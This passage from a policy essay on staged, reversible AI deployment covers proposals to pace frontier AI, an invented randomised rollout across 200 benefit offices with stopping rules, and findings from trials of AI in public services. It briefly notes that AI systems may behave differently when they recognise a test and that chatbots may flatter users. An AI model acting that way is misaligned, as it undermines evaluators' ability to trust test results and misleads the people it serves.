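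The case for early action therefore depends on how fast a harm spreads, and Kolt and colleagues limit it to harms that spread quickly. The case is weak when a harm grows slowly, as a gradual loss of skill among doctors would. Early action can also have harmful side effects, as Sri Lanka's sudden fertiliser ban did.

### Slow the pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one. One signatory, Edward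 Hughes, added that slower progress would give people time to understand changes across society.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and proposes a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and VandeHei and Allen describe them:

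- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model from the start of training or internal use.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as examiners do in banks.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
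- A qualified agency would block models that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait, which could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on superintelligence. Parekh notes that they proposed neither a waiting period nor a role for government in enforcing the limits.

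Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes that once AI starts to improve itself, it might take six more generations of models to become far more capable. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

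Sacks objects for the opposite reason. In September he told companies they were free to slow down, but should not ask for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He later called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Large developers can absorb fixed costs that makers of small custom models cannot. For example, a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

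Exempting small models would remove most of that burden, but VandeHei and Allen point out that AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise with few safeguards. A rule that slows everyone could also protect whoever is already ahead, and OpenAI itself argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

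Sacks's alternative, slowing down voluntarily, faces the prisoner's dilemma. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but by early December VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI instead of companies or national governments.

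Amodei's waiting period would slow the development of new models but would not space out their deployment. Ninety days would be long enough to notice that a chatbot flatters its users, but would not have been long enough to see the effects on pupils' learning or young workers' jobs.

### Where the three positions part

The three positions make different assumptions about how soon a harm becomes visible, whether people can undo it and how much testing reveals before release. These facts vary from one harm to another, so no position fits every case:

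| Possible harm | Time to first evidence | Can people undo it? | Can tests find it before release? | Position that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters its users | Days | Yes, in about a day | Yes, if someone tests for it | Deploy early and correct |
| Doctors become less skilled without AI | Years | Perhaps, with practice | Only in a long trial with days off AI | Build resilience |
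| Firms hire fewer beginners | Years | Slowly | No | Build resilience |
| Attackers misuse a powerful model with published weights | Uncertain | No, once people have copies | Partly | Slow the pace |

One especially hard question is how much testing can reveal. Castro expects research and testing to reduce uncertainty while AI advances. The panellists in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* were less hopeful, because they think AI's abilities are growing faster than scientists' understanding of its behaviour. One of them, the physicist Surya Ganguli, said that AI models interacting with each other could develop properties that no single model has. Testing models one at a time would miss these properties, just as testing pension schemes separately missed the effect of many funds being forced to sell at once. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results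 are weaker evidence than they would be for a vaccine.

How easily a deployment can be reversed also depends on how soon someone notices the harm. The longer a school takes to find out that chatbots are hurting its pupils, the more courses its teachers will have rebuilt around the chatbots, and the less it can rely on correcting the harm later.

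## What would a staged and reversible AI deployment look like?

A government that introduces AI in its own offices controls who gets the system and when. Britain's official *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests that departments use this control to choose at random who gets a system first, and to measure conditions before it arrives.

### An illustration: 200 benefit offices

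Suppose an agency wants an AI system to read benefit claims and advise staff whether to approve them. The agency has 200 offices, each of which serves its own district and refuses about 100 claims a month. (The agency and its figures are invented.)

The agency names three side effects to watch for and records all three for a year before launch. Staff might wrongly refuse more claims, they might lose the skill to judge claims unaided, and people refused by mistake might add to the work of charities and councils.

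To count wrong refusals, someone has to reinvestigate a random sample of refusals. The US Department of Labor does this for unemployment benefit, using new interviews as well as the old files. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over ten years were wrong. The rate depends heavily on what counts as wrong. In California in 2023, 97% of refusals for insufficient earnings contained some error, but only 26% of them turned away a person who qualified. The imaginary agency counts a refusal as wrong only if the person qualified.

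It then draws the order of the offices by lot:

| Month | What happens | Offices using the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 offices start, with all staff using it | 32 |
| 9 | 32 more start, with half their staff using it | 64 |
| 18 | 64 more start, and the half-staffed group moves to full use | 128 |
| 27 | The last 72 start | 200 |
| 42 | Final evaluation is due | 200 |
| 48 | Permission ends unless parliament renews it | 0 or 200 |

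Giving the system to only half the staff in some offices tests whether it affects their colleagues, just as the French job-placement trial tested whether helping some job-seekers affected others. For example, staff with the system might finish the easy claims quickly and leave the hard ones to everyone else.

The nine-month gap follows from the spacing rule. The agency's inspectors re-check ten refusals a month in each office for five months and need up to two more months to finish their interviews. If managers then take a month to decide, they can act in month 8, before a second group of offices joins.

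### How many offices should go first?

Suppose 12% of refusals are wrong without the system, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 17%. The number of refusals it must re-check in each group, with and without AI, is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is 0.12 and *p*₁ is 0.17. That gives 775 refusals. (The simpler formula for rare harms leaves out the terms in brackets because they are close to 1.)

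This would be enough if every refusal were independent, but refusals from one office resemble one another because its staff share a manager and local habits. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* therefore recommends multiplying the number by a "design effect" of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of refusals re-checked per office and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than refusals from different offices) to 1 (identical). *ρ* is usually between 0.01 and 0.05, according to *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, the plan for a Vietnamese trial.

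With 50 refusals per office and a *ρ* of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98. The agency needs 1,534 refusals in each group, or 31 offices. It adds one more because the formula is slightly too optimistic for small numbers of offices. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Rise in wrong refusals | Offices per group, *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.02 | *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12% to 15% | 61 | 81 | 141 |
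| From 12% to 17% | 24 | 31 | 54 |
| From 12% to 22% | 7 | 9 | 16 |

With a *ρ* of 0.05, the agency could not reliably detect a rise of 3 percentage points, because it would need two groups of 141 offices, more than it has. Re-checking more refusals in each office helps little, since doubling the number to 100 reduces the first wave only from 31 offices to 24.

The agency should estimate *ρ* from its year of records before it fixes the size of the first wave. Error rates can vary widely from place to place. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists case and procedural error rates in American food benefits from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

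### When should the rollout stop?

Checking the results more than once saves time but raises the chance of a false alarm, so statisticians demand stronger evidence at early checks. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule for a trial with one check halfway through, which is to stop if the harm is more than 2.37 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). In the benefits example, that means a rise in wrong refusals of about 5 percentage points at the halfway check, while a rise of about 3 points would be enough at the end.

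*Design optimisation and post-trial analysis in group sequential stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Grayling and Robertson, 2018) shows how to set such limits for rollouts that reach places in a random order. If the intervention has no effect, planned checks can reduce the expected number of measurements by up to 30%.

An average can hide harm to a minority. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, a treatment that badly harmed 10% of participants and did nothing to the rest triggered the stopping rule less than 20% of the time. If the AI system misread the accounts of self-employed people, who make up a tenth of refusals, and wrong refusals among them rose from 12% to 22%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. The agency could catch this by re-checking ten refusals per office from self-employed people and applying a separate stopping rule to them. But it would have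 to identify the group in advance or use a statistical method, such as the one Adam and colleagues propose, that searches the data for groups who are doing badly.

Measuring loss of skill needs a different comparison. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes over time. They propose staggering when people lose the tool as well as when they get it.

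Suppose staff who have never had the system judge 80% of test claims correctly. Staff using it for the first time get 88% right, staff who have used it for a year get 85%, and staff who lose it after a year get 74%. A trial that only compared staff who had used the system for a year with staff who had never had it would show a gain of 5 points. It would miss the drop from 88% to 85% as people grew used to the system, and the 6-point drop in their unaided accuracy.

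The agency writes its rules down before launch. Each compares offices using the system with offices still waiting:

| Side effect | Result that triggers the rule | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 5 points higher at the halfway check, or 3 at the end | Withdraw the system |
| Loss of skill | 5 points fewer test claims judged correctly without AI | Add no offices, and schedule more work without AI |
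| Work for charities and councils | 10% more requests for help over refused claims | Add no offices until inspectors find the cause |

The third rule depends on charities and councils counting requests the same way everywhere, so the agency should pay them to do it. The agency's contract should also bar the supplier from changing the AI model during a stage, except to repair a fault. Otherwise nobody will know which version produced the results.

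### Keeping a way back

The offices need enough staff to go back to working without the system. Suppose AI lets eight people do the work of ten. If an office cuts its staff to eight and then loses the system, it can handle only 80% of its claims, and after five months it is a month behind. The agency should therefore keep all ten until parliament renews the system. Staff can use the time AI saves to re-check refused claims, and regular days without AI keep everyone in practice. Keeping all ten means giving up most of the savings for four years, which a finance ministry will not like.

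Frazier acknowledges in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that end dates have a poor record. Legislators may promise a faithful review to win votes and then lose interest, or an evaluation may leave out something critical. He recommends setting the criteria for renewal in advance and using independent evaluators. He also suggests a "sunrise clause", under which a law takes effect only once the enforcing body shows that it is ready. In the benefits example, no office would start until the inspectors had finished a year of re-checks.

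### What trials of AI in public services have found

The people who process claims are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, who answered difficult questions about food benefits. Those without AI got 49% right. Suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised this by 27 percentage points.

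On the questions where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 18 points. The damage was worst on easy questions, where correct suggestions raised accuracy from 75% to 85% and wrong ones cut it to 30%. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right about 81% of the time before it helps with easy questions, though this estimate is rough because the comparison included only four of them. A real chatbot built for such caseworkers was right on 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% of a sample of open ones. These results suggest that an agency should re-check simple refusals as well as complicated ones, or switch the system on only for hard claims.

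The caseworkers had almost no idea how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04.

Staff opinion was also a poor guide in Colorado. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims. Eight officials worked on real but old claims in a closed computer system, so no claimant could be harmed, and used AI in some weeks but not in others. All eight called it useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could be due to chance, and reviewers who did not know which drafts involved AI saw no overall difference in quality.

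A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the system look like a success. Reviewers preferred the AI's own drafts to the questions officials originally sent by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred the questions that officials in the trial wrote without AI to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. The officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled, had more time, or taken more care because they were in a trial. Magesh and colleagues conclude that sandboxes are essential but cannot replace evaluation in real use, and recommend introducing such systems gradually.

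A pilot can lead a government to abandon a system. Amsterdam developed an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for investigation, found bias in testing and revised it. The city dropped it after a live pilot from April to August 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the bias analysis was inconclusive and the algorithm seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. The city had these results within a year and had not yet come to depend on the system. Computer Weekly reports that Sweden's social insurance agency introduced a comparable scoring system in 2013 and stopped using it only during an inspection by the data protection authority, whose findings appeared in November 2025.

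Hospitals have gone furthest with random rollouts. The University of Wisconsin's hospitals introduced AI note-taking to groups of staff in stages because they could not start everyone at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned nationwide trial in Brazil in which whole cities would switch to AI-assisted X-ray reading at different times. A staged lottery across 200 benefit offices is therefore ambitious but practical.

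### What could companies do?

Users of consumer products can switch to a rival, so release by region would work only for a new kind of product, such as an AI companion for children, and only if regulators applied the same schedule to every company. Release by user group is simpler. A company could offer a product to adults first, though that would reveal little about its effects on children.

A small first group is enough to find many harms to individuals. If a company with 500 million users gives a new model to 1% of them, 5 million people have it, and a harm that affects one user in 100,000 should occur about 50 times. Someone still has to connect those cases to the model, which approved researchers could do by linking hospital records to the company's usage data in a secure facility, under privacy rules. At a minimum, companies could publish monthly counts of use by region, age group and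 type of task.

Researchers can also study products that are already available to everyone. The British guidance suggests offering encouragement or training to people chosen at random. Suppose 40% of pupils use a chatbot in schools without chatbot lessons, and 60% do in schools randomly chosen to receive free ones. If average test scores are 1 point lower in the schools with lessons, the loss per additional user is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points. This assumes that the lessons affect scores only by increasing use. This design also needs about 25 times as many pupils as a trial that gives the chatbot to everyone in one group and nobody in the other, because the difference to be detected is a fifth as large.

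To measure AI's effects on jobs and schooling, governments need to start collecting statistics before anyone suspects a problem, as Canada did with its survey of children. They could count new hires each month by age and occupation, and test pupils in the same sample of schools every year without letting them use AI. IDinsight's *Applying AI to improve your program?* also recommends recording factors that may affect who benefits, such as how good teachers were before they had AI.

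Fixed waits between stages suit only harms that show up quickly, because no company will hold back a model for years. For harms that appear slowly, collecting regular statistics and keeping a working alternative are more realistic than waiting. For faster harms, a regulator could shorten the wait when the evidence is good, as in an adaptive speed limit.

### Benefits delayed and unequal access

Staging delays the benefits of a system that works. If the system would cut the rate of wrong refusals by 5 percentage points, offices following the agency's schedule would wrongly refuse about 17,600 claims that they would have decided correctly under an immediate launch. Suppose the system instead raised the rate by 5 points. It would cause 1,440 additional wrong refusals if the agency withdrew it after nine months in 32 offices, but 38,000 if the agency launched it everywhere and took as long to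 end it as Australia took to end Robodebt.

With those numbers, staging prevents more wrong refusals than it causes only if the chance that the system is harmful is above about a third. That threshold is high mostly because the later stages are slow. If the agency brings in all the remaining offices at month 9 when the first results are good, the delay causes 7,560 wrong refusals and the threshold falls to 17%. A plan therefore needs a rule for speeding up as well as one for stopping. Speeding up removes the waiting offices, which are the best comparison for slower effects such as loss of skill, so the agency might keep a few of them waiting.

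Any gradual rollout treats districts differently for a while, and choosing the order by lottery at least prevents the best-connected districts from going first. Some people will also object that a claimant's treatment should not depend on a lottery, but giving everyone access at once does not make the benefits equal either. IDinsight points out that when chatbots replace visits from farm advisers, motivated farmers who are good with technology gain most and may take customers from other farmers.

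### Officials who ignore results and companies that leave

The essay *Policy changes should be rolled out gradually* proposes introducing British laws in randomly chosen places first, after which a committee would have to extend, expand or end the trial. Its author judged that, of ten recent acts of Parliament, three would suit this approach well and five could be made to fit awkwardly. The author thinks governments are unlikely to adopt the idea, because they want results before the next election and because their successors can more easily cancel a policy that is not yet nationwide.

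A required review may not change anything. Frazier notes that nine American agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. But a later study found that 22 agencies had revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of reviews, so reviews can work when officials take them seriously. Britain's evaluation handbook gained an annex on "Test and Learn" in May 2026, according to the Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). Universal Credit's managers used the same phrase, so the label alone guarantees little. In the benefits example, an independent statistics office could publish each result on a fixed date, and the next stage could begin only after the office confirmed that no limit had been crossed. A minister could still overrule the office, but would have to do so in public.

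Companies may respond to strict rules by moving to places with laxer ones. This matters little for a government buying a system for its own offices, because the supplier has to accept the buyer's terms wherever it is based. Rules for consumer products can also apply to anyone who sells in a country, regardless of where their head office is. Companies can still launch there late or not at all, and a small country has less power to prevent that than the United States or the European Union. Small companies may be the first to stay away. Frazier reports that complying with the EU's privacy law cost Fortune 500 companies around $16 million and medium-sized businesses $3 million, which was a much heavier burden on the medium-sized businesses relative to their size. Regulators could limit the burden on smaller companies by requiring staged release only above a certain number of users, which would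 also concentrate monitoring on products large enough to affect a whole society.
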